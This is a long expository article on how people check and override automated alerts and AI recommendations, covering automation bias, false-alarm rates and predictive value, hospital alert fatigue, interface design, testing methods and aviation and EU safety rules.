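Beck and colleagues' results look more like people becoming less willing to reject figures than becoming worse at telling right from wrong, although the paper emphasises the missed errors. Accuracy rose by two points when four of the seven figures were wrong, so the rate of false rejections must have fallen by more than the rate of missed errors rose. If people missed 3 points more of the wrong figures, for example, they must have rejected about 9 points fewer of the correct ones. The extra work may have discouraged careless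 rejections as well as justified ones. It may also have prompted people to look for the right value and discover that the AI's figure was correct.

The researchers describe participants' tendency to avoid the extra work as weak. The type of error seems to have mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

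Beck and colleagues suggest that if a system needs corrected values, one group should judge the AI's output and another should supply the corrections, so that nobody creates more work for themselves by reporting an error. A hospital or control room may not have enough staff for that, but its software could let a person reject an output immediately and fill in the details later.

### Buttons, defaults and reasons

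The effect of extra work depends on what is at stake. Suppose an operator has checked the evidence and thinks there is a probability *q* that the alert is wrong. Let *W* be the loss from following a wrong alert, *R* the loss from rejecting a right one, and *k* the extra work of rejecting compared with accepting. Overriding is worthwhile when

q × W > (1 − q) × R + k

which is the same as

q > (R + k) / (R + W)

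If accepting a wrong alert or rejecting a correct one wastes 60 seconds, and rejecting takes no extra work, the operator should override when the alert is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If rejecting takes 30 seconds longer than accepting, that threshold rises to 75%, so an operator who is 70% sure that the alert is wrong would accept it. If each mistake wastes 600 seconds, the same extra work raises the threshold only to 52.5%.

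That suggests extra work should matter little when mistakes are serious, but the operator may not be the person harmed by a mistake. A busy doctor who has to spend 30 seconds writing a justification may give that time more weight than it has in the formula, because it is the patient who suffers the effects of a wrong prescription.

Several common controls make accepting easier than rejecting:

| Control | Why accepting is easier | A more equal version |
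|---|---|---|
| One-click acceptance | Rejecting requires opening a menu or entering a value | Accept and reject buttons of the same size on the same screen |
| Preselected option | Pressing "Continue" accepts the recommendation | No option selected until the person chooses |
| Mandatory reason for rejection | Accepting requires no reason | A short reason for either choice, or for neither |

The annotation experiment is most relevant to the first row and provides less direct evidence about preselected options. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people labelling text could choose from ten suggestions. When the right label was among them, they took a median of only two seconds. They also produced 12% more labels than people without suggestions, and the suggestions changed how often they searched for other labels. Preselecting one suggestion would make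 accepting it even easier, but the experiment only displayed suggestions and did not preselect any.

Mandatory reasons could work in either direction. A doctor might accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid typing, or might realise while typing that there is no good reason to reject it. Beck and colleagues leave open whether professionals such as loan officers would follow an AI more often if rejecting its advice required extra documentation. Reasons can also help an organisation find faults in its alerts, but asking for them only after rejections will produce no record of why people accepted wrong alerts. (Repeated alerts, which people may learn to dismiss without reading, raise a separate problem covered in the next section.)

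Making alerts equally easy to accept and reject is a useful design rule because designers can test it. They can count the clicks and keystrokes for each choice and time how long each takes. They can also randomly assign people to an equal or unequal version, with the same mixture of right and wrong alerts. If the annotation results apply here, people using the equal version will reject more of both the right and wrong alerts. But if ignoring a real fire is far worse than an unnecessary shutdown, a designer may have good reason to make a fire alarm harder to reject than to accept.

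### Where a delay is unsafe

The wait in the meal experiment lasted 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying directly towards each other at 250 metres per second each get 15 kilometres closer. A collision-avoidance system that asked a pilot to form an opinion first could use up the time needed to turn away. Extra steps are safe only if they leave enough time to respond. If a collision is 40 seconds away and the manoeuvre takes 15 seconds, the pilot has at most 25 seconds to notice the alert, check it and decide.

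A forcing step need not delay the whole alert, even when there is time for one. A control-room system can sound an alarm for low cooling flow immediately, then ask the operator for a likely cause before showing its own diagnosis. If the flow approaches a dangerous level before the operator answers, the system can show the diagnosis and recommended action anyway.

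## What happens when alerts are frequent and mostly false?

When a system looks for a rare event, most of its alerts can be false even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 cases, 1% of which are real events. It detects 90% of the real events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. The operator receives 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about 15% of the alerts are true.

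That share is the system's positive predictive value, or PPV. If *b* is the share of cases that are real events, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

If 10% of the cases were real events, the same system would give 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, for a PPV of 67%. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false-alarm rate for a system even if 85% of its alerts are false in use. The corresponding measure for cases without an alert is the negative predictive value, the share of them that are not real events. In the first example it is 99.9%, because only 10 of those 9,415 cases are real events.

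### When is it right to override most alerts?

A perfect operator would act on the 90 true alerts and override the 495 false ones, an override rate of 85%. An operator who overrode 85% of alerts at random would have the same rate but would ignore about 76 of the 90 true alerts. Because the rate is the same in both cases, a high override rate does not show that the interface is bad or the staff careless.

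The earlier rule for when to check an alert assumed that operators follow the alerts they don't check, but they can also ignore them. Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), presents a rule proposed by Yang that allows for both choices, again assuming that a check always reveals the truth. Let *K* be the cost of checking, *M* the loss from ignoring a true alert instead of acting on it, and *N* the loss from acting on a false alert instead of ignoring it. Checking is the best policy when

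K/M < PPV < 1 − K/N

The operator should ignore alerts with a PPV below that range and act without checking on those above it. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, a needless response wastes five minutes, and ignoring a true alert does as much harm as losing an hour. The operator should then check whenever the PPV is between 0.8% and 90%, which includes the system above. But if ignoring a true alert does only as much harm as losing three minutes, the lower limit rises to 17%, and the operator should ignore every alert with a PPV of 15%.

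### Moving the alarm threshold

Lowering an alarm's threshold makes it catch more events but also raise more false alarms. The table shows how the system above would perform at different thresholds if its ability to tell events from non-events stayed the same (d′ of about 2.9).

| Real events detected | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 70 | 81 | 46% |
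| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 99% | 27% | 99 | 2,715 | 4% |

Raising detection from 90% to 99% catches nine more events but adds about 2,200 false alerts. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) attributes the many false alarms in safety-related work to this kind of choice, in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

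A more sensitive setting can lead operators to respond to fewer real events if its false alarms make them ignore true ones. Suppose operators act on 95% of true alerts at the middle setting but only 80% at the most sensitive one. They would then respond to about 86 events at the middle setting and 79 at the most sensitive, even though the most sensitive setting detected more.

Filtering out doubtful alarms involves the same trade-off. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) compared two ways of suppressing false alarms in intensive care, one of which also accounted for how reliable the evidence was. In a test with degraded heart signals, that method had a lower measured risk (0.016 versus 0.035) but suppressed fewer false alarms.

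More accurate detection can raise the PPV without missing more events. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues of systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. Staff had to assess 7.1 patients to find each true case when they used traditional scores, and 4.9 when they used statistical models. These are PPVs of about 14% and 20%, so about four in five alerts were false even with the statistical models.

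### Crying wolf

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) separated compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). This distinction suggests that false alarms and misses should have different effects. False alarms should reduce compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance, so operators keep checking the raw data even when the system is silent and have less time for other work.

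Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 publications, in which people did a second task while using an imperfect alarm, broadly supports this. The share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points for each 10-point increase in positive predictive value (PPV), and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points for each 10-point increase in negative predictive value. People also checked more when the system was less accurate, though only three publications measured checking after alarms and two measured it after silences.

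These slopes cannot show whether each kind of error affects only one habit, and experiments have given different results. Schuler describes two by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues. In the first, published in 2006, false alarms and misses had largely separate effects. In the second, published in 2007, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage people's opinion of the whole system.

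### The cockpit traffic display

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested how a lower alert threshold affects a pilot's other work. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a simplified version of flying. They also watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles, aided by an alert that was right about 75% of the time. Twelve pilots used an alert system that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events. In a second experiment, another 12 used one that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

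The pilots with more false alarms and fewer misses did better at both tasks. Their average tracking error was 11% lower (244.7, compared with 273.7), which suggests that they spent less time watching the traffic display for conflicts the system had missed. They were also more sensitive to conflicts (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89). Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, because the two alert systems were almost equally good at detecting conflicts. They suggest that responding more slowly gave these pilots more time to see how a conflict was developing.

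When tracking was easy, pilots responded about a second more slowly with the system that gave more false alarms, which is some sign of the cry-wolf effect. The researchers also measured compliance by how quickly pilots responded to correct alerts, and reliance by how slowly they responded to conflicts the system had missed. With ordinary on/off alerts, both were higher in the second experiment, although compliance should have fallen. In the paper's discussion, the researchers say that reliance was lower in that experiment, which contradicts their own results. The experiments therefore support the idea that fewer misses free attention for other work, but they do not show that false alarms and misses have separate effects.

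The two experiments were also a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, because most alerts in both were true. The PPV was 78% in the first, based on the reported event counts, and 70% in the second, according to Wickens and Colcombe. They warn against assuming that a low threshold would still help when the PPV is well below 50%.

### Telling people that the false-alarm rate has changed

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether people respond differently to false alarms if they know how many to expect. Seventy people recruited at a university searched for mines in sonar images, half of which contained mines. In two of the four test blocks, software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one of these blocks and 24% in the other. The researchers set its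 miss rate so that it was right 83% of the time in both. They told half the participants which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect.

Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine as false alarms increased, the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect predicts. Their criterion (c) fell from 1.12 at the lower false-alarm rate to 1.01 at the higher one, while the informed participants' criterion hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). Informed participants trusted the software more, but neither group's trust depended significantly on the false-alarm rate.

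The uninformed group may have been influenced by the software marking mines more often. The PPV was still about 79% at the higher false-alarm rate, so people had little reason to start ignoring the boxes. They could also see the sonar image and had no second task. The result shows that more false alarms do not always reduce compliance, but it provides little evidence about alerts that are mostly false.

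It is also unclear why the informed group stayed steady. The instructions printed in the paper said that the software might detect fewer mines at the setting with more false alarms, when it actually detected more. If participants heard that version, they may have been correcting for the error. The software did not help them much in any case. Average accuracy was 81% and 82% with it, and 84% in the later of the two blocks without it.

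### Access to the raw data

In a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler also describes, participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose PPV (the share of alarms that are true) ranged from 10% to 90%. When they could not check the alarms, many people chose an all-or-nothing policy, and some ignored at least 90% of alarms when the PPV was 50% or lower. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they went back to ignoring alarms when their other task was more demanding.

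An interface that makes the evidence behind an alarm easy to check may reduce the cry-wolf effect without reducing the number of false alarms. It will probably help least when operators are busiest, which is also when alarm floods occur.

Feedback might help people use good alarms, but it may not stop them from using poor ones. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products as intact or faulty with an alarm that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Without feedback, students made too little use of the better alarm. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better alarm and improved their results, but it did not reduce their use of the worse one.

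### Override rates in hospitals

Hospitals have the best-known problem with overridden alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. It also cites a review which found that alerts in prescribing software had a low positive predictive value because many were not clinically relevant.

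Many people attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts stop paying attention to them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes a large academic health system where inpatient pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time, an average of less than five seconds each. That is enough time to dismiss a warning about something the doctor has already considered, but not to look up a test result.

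To distinguish fatigue from good judgment, researchers would need to decide independently which alerts deserved a response, then see whether clinicians' responses to those alerts declined over time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a method that can help with the first step. It uses records showing that a patient can tolerate a drug to find allergy alerts that are probably wrong. Overriding such an alert would usually be correct, but according to the study, overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to eventually dismiss true alerts as well.

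Override rates can also vary greatly between patients who trigger the same alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall.

| Group | Alerts overridden |
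|---|---|
| Patient had taken this type of painkiller before | 60% |
| Patient had not taken it before (calculated) | 4% |
| Patient breaks down the drug poorly | 30% |
| Patient has a milder form of the problem | 39% |
| Emergency clinicians | 4% |
| Rheumatologists | 57% |

Clinicians seem to have used what they knew about the patient. They were much more likely to override the alert if the patient had taken a similar drug before, and somewhat less likely if the genetic problem was more serious. These patterns would be hard to explain if clinicians were dismissing alerts without reading them. However, the patterns do not prove the overrides were safe, since a patient who has tolerated a drug for a week may still be harmed by taking it for a year. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, and never higher in between, so there was no sign of growing fatigue with this alert.

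Some alerts reach the wrong person or appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a pop-up that asks doctors to verify the list of drugs a patient takes at home. It appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The list is unverified, but the doctor can't do anything useful about it yet. A designer could fix this by delaying the alert until the pharmacist has finished, without changing how the system detects unverified lists.

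### Pop-ups and passive notices

An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up, requires a response before the person can continue, while a passive alert, such as an icon or a line in the patient's record, can go unnoticed. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. When a statistical model estimated a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at 2% or more, the software suggested that the clinician assess the patient. It showed both a pop-up and a notice in the patient summary in 289 visits, and only the notice in another 307. Clinicians could open the same message by hovering over the notice.

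| Outcome | Pop-up and notice | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |
| Recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The pop-up had a very large effect, but counting clicks overstates it. Only about half of clinicians' decisions to assess a patient after a pop-up led to a documented assessment, compared with 11 of 12 after a notice alone. Some clinicians may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked the option to assess just to clear the screen.

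The notice may even have done harm. In the previous year, when the same clinics had neither alert, clinicians documented assessments for about 8% of similar patients, twice the rate with the notice alone. Clinicians used to pop-ups might have relied on them, taking their absence as a sign that the patient was not at risk. The researchers searched the earlier notes for the same terms as in the trial, but the patients may have differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

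The trial cannot show whether the pop-up prevented any suicide attempts, because the records contained none in either group. The model predicted an average risk of about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Unless some attempts are missing from the hospital's records, the model greatly overestimated the risk, and nearly all of its alerts were false in the sense that no attempt followed. An assessment may still be worthwhile when most alerts are false, because it is quick and a suicide attempt is so serious.

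The evidence on passive prescribing alerts is also limited. In the review of prescribing alerts, every study of passive alerts reported positive results, but none was a randomised trial. The review also describes an alert that caused clinically important delays in treatment. It was close to a "hard stop", which prevents the clinician from going ahead.

Sounds can also interrupt people. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, when false alarms and misses were equal in number, pilots detected conflicts better with spoken alerts than with visual ones (d′ of 2.14 and 1.37), and their tracking was no worse. With more false alarms, tracking error was about 5% higher with spoken alerts than with visual ones, though the evidence was weak. Interrupting people may be worthwhile when alerts are rare but not when they are frequent.

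### Severity tiers, grouping and repetition

Designers can limit interruptions by dividing alerts into severity tiers, such as pop-ups for dangerous drug combinations and passive notices for minor ones. The closest evidence comes from a trial that removed lower-risk alerts altogether. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) studied 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk combinations. With the new software, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after adjustment for differences between units and patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

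Dangerous prescriptions are a better outcome to measure than clicks, but the figure does not show how many patients avoided harm or how much of the benefit came from removing minor alerts. Only five of the nine units already had interaction alerts. The new software added them in the other four, where they could have reduced dangerous combinations even if nobody had alert fatigue.

A severity label also differs from the graded alarms covered earlier, which show how likely a fault is. A warning about a fatal interaction can be labeled "severe" and still be wrong 99 times in 100. If the most prominent tier has many such alerts, clinicians may learn to dismiss it too. Designers therefore need to consider both PPV and severity when deciding which alerts should interrupt.

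Grouping alerts can reduce interruptions without removing information. If one new drug interacts with three others, the software can show one message listing all three interactions instead of three pop-ups. But a clinician who recognises the first item as unimportant may dismiss the whole message, including a serious interaction further down. Putting the most serious item first and letting clinicians respond to each one separately should reduce that risk.

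Repeated alerts can annoy people and distort override rates. Suppose ten patients each trigger one alert, and the clinician accepts five and overrides five for good reasons. If the software repeats each overridden alert at the next four visits, and the clinician makes the same decision each time, the override rate rises from 50% to 83%. A designer could have the software record the reason for an override and suppress the alert until something relevant changes, such as the dose or a kidney test result.

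*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that Ancker and colleagues found clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but visits with more alerts may also have had a larger share of irrelevant ones.

### Do frequent alerts help patients?

Systems that warn of patient deterioration can raise many false alarms and still miss many cases. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2, the standard score in English hospitals, produces many false positives. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events. A nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert could therefore miss a patient who is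 getting worse.

Even so, a large trial suggests that such alerts can save lives. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, Arabi and colleagues studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards introduced alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at different times in random order. The trial compared patients who triggered alerts with patients who met the same criteria on wards where staff did not see the alerts. Within 12 hours, those on wards with screening were 1.3 times as likely to have a blood test for lactate, a sign of sepsis, and about twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening.

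The alerts were frequent, occurring for 14.6% of patients in the screening group, but they came with training and clear expectations. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were expected to acknowledge them, document a response and consider treatment. The trial compared this whole package with no visible alerts, so it does not show which part helped or whether a less intrusive display would have worked as well. It also ran from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic was changing which patients were in hospital, and there was more screening on the wards in the later months. The researchers' adjustments may not have removed all of the pandemic's influence.

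Alerts can also change treatment when they report something doctors have already measured. *T-TEER Cuts Heart Failure Hospitalizations by 40%* (2026), a blog post, summarises a trial at 35 American hospitals in which software notified clinicians when a heart scan showed severe valve disease. Of the patients whose clinicians received alerts, 13% had a valve procedure and 23% saw a specialist heart team, compared with 10% and 18% of the others. These alerts were presumably right far more often than predictions of sepsis or suicide, yet most patients still had neither a valve procedure nor a heart team visit during the study.

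Few studies of early warning systems report lower mortality. It accounted for six of the 70 outcomes reported in *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, a systematic review, while earlier warning accounted for 14. Many studies may not have measured deaths or had enough patients to detect a difference, so the other systems did not necessarily fail. An earlier warning helps a patient only if someone responds to it and an effective treatment is available.

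## How can an alert interface be tested, and what do safety rules require?

The Saudi sepsis trial measured whether alerts helped patients, but could not show whether staff caught incorrect alerts. To find that out, testers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually have to create the errors themselves.

### What should a test include?

An airline comparing two displays for engine-fire messages would need to test them with working pilots who are kept as busy as they are on a real flight. With nothing else to do, pilots could check every message, and the airline would not learn which checks they skip under pressure. Testers can't correct for this afterwards, because the effect of overload varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. It found that overloaded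 users sometimes follow the AI to save effort and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet knows why.

The pilots also need gauges that contradict the wrong message, so the simulator must not send the same false reading to both.

The test should cover silence as well as false alerts:

| Actual condition | Machine's output | Correct response | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 engine on fire | "No. 1 engine fire" | Shut down No. 1 | Rejecting a right alert |
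| No fire | "No. 1 engine fire" | Leave both engines running | Commission error |
| No. 2 engine on fire | "No. 1 engine fire" | Shut down No. 2 | Commission error, with the real fire still burning |
| No. 2 engine on fire | None | Shut down No. 2 | Omission error |
| No fire | None | Keep flying | Needless shutdown |

A design can reduce one kind of error and increase another. In the British mammogram experiment, readers with AI cleared more of the healthy images the AI had falsely marked but caught fewer of the cancers it had missed.

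Some pilots should face the same events without the alert system, because some would misdiagnose the engine even without it. If each pilot flies both with and without alerts, the order should be random so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Practice may have had this effect in several of the medical experiments.

The airline should report results separately for right and wrong outputs, which also lets it calculate discernment (d′) and caution (c). A single accuracy score can rank the worse pilot higher. If 95% of alerts are right, a pilot who obeys all of them scores 95%, while a pilot who catches half the wrong alerts but also rejects 3% of the right ones scores 94.7%.

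Eye-tracking, or a record of which screens pilots opened, would help show whether those who followed a wrong alert had looked at the contrary evidence. Asking pilots how well they kept track of events is a poor substitute. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) cites research in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic were less aware of the situation than those who actively controlled it, even though they might rate their awareness just as highly.

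### How many wrong alerts are enough?

A realistic test of a good system produces very few wrong outputs. If the system is right 95% of the time, an operator who works through 40 cases will see two wrong outputs. Twenty operators would make 800 decisions, only 40 of them about wrong outputs.

Suppose the operators accept 12 of those 40, or 30%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

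where *p* is the acceptance rate and *n* the number of observations. Here the margin is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. If one of each operator's two wrong outputs is a false alert and the other a silence, there are only 20 observations of each, and the margin for a 30% error rate grows to 20 points.

Even these margins are too optimistic. The formula treats every observation as independent, but an operator who accepts one wrong alert is probably more likely than others to accept the next. A standard correction divides *n* by

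1 + (m − 1)r

where *m* is the number of wrong outputs each operator sees and *r* is the correlation between one operator's responses. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and an acceptance rate of 30%.

| Operators | Wrong outputs each | Observations | Margin if independent | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 14 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 16 | 320 | 5 points | 12 points |
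| 160 | 2 | 320 | 5 points | 6 points |

Adding operators helps much more than adding trials. With 20 operators and this correlation, no number of trials would bring the margin below about 11 points.

The wrong alerts also have to vary. If all 160 operators see the same two, the airline learns a lot about those two and little about others. The chest X-ray experiment had this problem because its miss rates depended on just four cancers. A better plan is to prepare a few dozen wrong alerts and give each operator a different pair.

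Comparing two displays takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong acceptances from 30% to 20%, testers need about 290 independent observations per display. With 40 per display, they could reliably detect only a difference as large as the one between 60% and 30%.

A perfect score can also make an interface look safer than it is. Operators who accept 7% of wrong alerts would still reject all 40 in a test about one time in 20. To rule out a 1% acceptance rate with the same confidence, testers would need around 300 wrong alerts with no acceptances.

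### Why might laboratory results not transfer to work?

Making the system wrong more often during a test provides more data, but it may also make people more careful, which would make the interface look safer than it is. Many of the experiments described earlier used aids that were wrong in about 17% to 30% of cases. By the trend in Schuler's meta-analysis, testing a system with 75% of its alerts true, when 95% normally are, would reduce the share of alerts that people obey without checking by about 14 percentage points.

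Testers can give each operator a long run of correct alerts followed by a wrong one. The first wrong alert is the most informative because it tests the habits operators formed while the system was working. Later wrong alerts show how operators behave once they know the system can fail, so testers should analyse them separately.

This approach needs many operators, but airlines already bring their pilots into simulators for regular training. If an airline added one wrong alert to the sessions of 400 pilots over a year, it would have 400 first encounters and a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. It would have to vary the faults, since pilots talk to each other. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator, so they might still be more suspicious there than on an ordinary flight.

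Inexperienced participants with little at stake could distort the results in the opposite direction. Students may check alerts less than pilots do, because following a wrong alert loses a student a few points but could crash a pilot's aircraft. Small payments may not fix this, as a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment. Because a high error rate and low stakes bias the results in opposite directions, we can't say in general whether laboratory studies overstate or understate the problem.

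Expertise might reduce automation bias, but Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results on whether experts showed it in studies of similar systems, which recommended one answer for the user to accept or reject. They also found that experts depend less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. Experts lose this advantage if a test hides the data or changes the task, as the chest X-ray experiment partly did by showing radiologists only frontal views.

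Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that too few studies test the people who will use a system, and that many describe their tasks poorly. They recommend that researchers report how much participants know about the field, AI and data analysis. Their survey covers work such as interpreting patient records, so its findings may not apply to an alarm that gives an operator only seconds to respond.

### What changes after months of use?

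Most experiments last an hour or two, but operators may use the same alert system for years. Over that time, they could learn where it fails, stop checking its alerts for errors, or start ignoring them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took into account that people's behaviour might change with repeated use.

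They define four effects that a trial should estimate. An imaginary alert system makes these easier to see. The table shows how often operators make the right decision on a given day:

| Operator's history | System off today | System on today |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | 80% | 90% |
| Has used it for every earlier case | 74% | 84% |

The immediate effect is the benefit on first use, here +10 points (from 80% to 90%). The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user when both have the system, here −6 points. Adding the two gives the global effect of +4 points, which is the difference between regular use and never having the system. The skilling effect is the difference between regular users who lose the system and people who never had it. Here the regular users get 74% right without the system, 6 points less than people who never had it. Vicente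 and Matute's participants showed something similar when they kept making the AI's errors after the researchers turned it off.

A short experiment would measure the 10-point gain but miss the decline. A longer one could also miss it if the system were turned on and off at random from case to case. Each operator would then have about half the normal exposure. If that exposure had half its full effect, operators would be right 87% of the time with the system and 77% without it. The trial would show a 10-point benefit, but the real benefit of adopting the system would be 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi show that designs like this give biased results if automation bias or alert fatigue grows, or if people gradually learn when to trust the system.

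Assigning some operators to use the system throughout and others never to use it avoids this bias and can measure the global effect efficiently. But this design can't show whether a small benefit comes from a poor system or from a good one that people have learned to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose adding two groups, one whose members start using the system at different times and one whose members stop at different times. Researchers can then compare new users with regular users, and people who have just lost the system with people who never had it. When operators aren't using the system, it still records the outputs it would have shown them.

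Researchers testing an alert interface should also estimate these effects separately for wrong alerts. If 5% of alerts are wrong and operators go from accepting 30% of them to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. A trial could easily miss that drop, even though operators now follow twice as many wrong alerts.

The design would be harder to use in a control room. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's decisions don't depend on whether colleagues have the system, but operators on the same shift share alarms and discuss them. Researchers would have to assign whole crews or plants, which leaves far fewer units to compare. They also assume that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, but a supplier may update its software every few months.

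Habits can form quickly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research in which untrained drivers began to misuse or misunderstand driver-assistance systems after only a few encounters. In another study it cites, people who first used a more capable system carried some of their trust over to other, possibly less capable systems. Testers should therefore record which systems participants have used before.

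### What do safety rules ask for?

If nobody tests an interface properly before people use it, accidents may be the first sign that it doesn't work. Kahn and colleagues describe the US road-safety regulator's investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to watch for its mistakes. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that included more prominent visual alerts. The regulator opened a new investigation four months later, and in November 2024 Kahn and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the changes had worked.

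Safety rules can try to prevent this by requiring particular design features, a testing process or a measured result. The table compares four sets of rules:

| Rules | What they cover | What they prescribe | Do they require evidence that operators catch wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airworthiness rule 25.1322 | Crew alerts in large aircraft | Design features | No |
| US aviation human factors standard, automation chapter | Air traffic and related systems | Design features and a testing process | Not specifically, but it requires tests with the automation failing |
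| US nuclear guidelines, NUREG-0700 | Control rooms and other plant interfaces | Design features, as criteria for reviewers | No, though plant reviews include separate performance tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Abilities that the design must give the people overseeing the system | No |

### Cockpit alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which took effect in 2011, requires cockpit alerts to give crews the information they need to identify a problem and work out what to do. The rule sorts alerts by urgency into warnings, cautions and advisories. It reserves red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions, and requires both types of alert to reach the crew through at least two senses.

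The rule also requires designs that minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. If a faulty alert interferes with flying, the crew must be able to silence it, but not with a control that they could operate by accident or out of habit. The display must then show clearly that they have suppressed the alert. These features help a crew that has already recognised a false alert, but the rule does not require evidence that crews will recognise one.

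Separate guidance, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), comes closer to the test described above. It recommends that manufacturers evaluate workload, possible crew errors and what happens when the alerting system fails, using a representative flight deck and pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise. But manufacturers don't have to follow this guidance, and its section on compliance sets no limit on how often pilots may follow a false alert. In an example from the US Department of Transportation (2013), manufacturers typically show compliance by describing each warning, caution and advisory light.

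The FAA guidance covers the engine-fire problem only in part. It warns against designs that could foreseeably lead a crew to mistake which engine a fire warning refers to, but this does not protect pilots when the alert itself is wrong. The guidance also tells manufacturers to verify that each alert leads the crew to the right checklist, and some aircraft display the checklist automatically. On those aircraft, an alert that names the wrong engine will also bring up the wrong checklist.

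### Air traffic systems

The FAA's human factors standard applies to equipment the agency itself uses for air traffic control and technical operations. The automation chapter of the 2003 edition requires testing with the automation both working and failing, and testing with representative users in realistic conditions before the system goes into service. Designers must also let users monitor the automation, and the chapter suggests access to the raw data as one way to do this.

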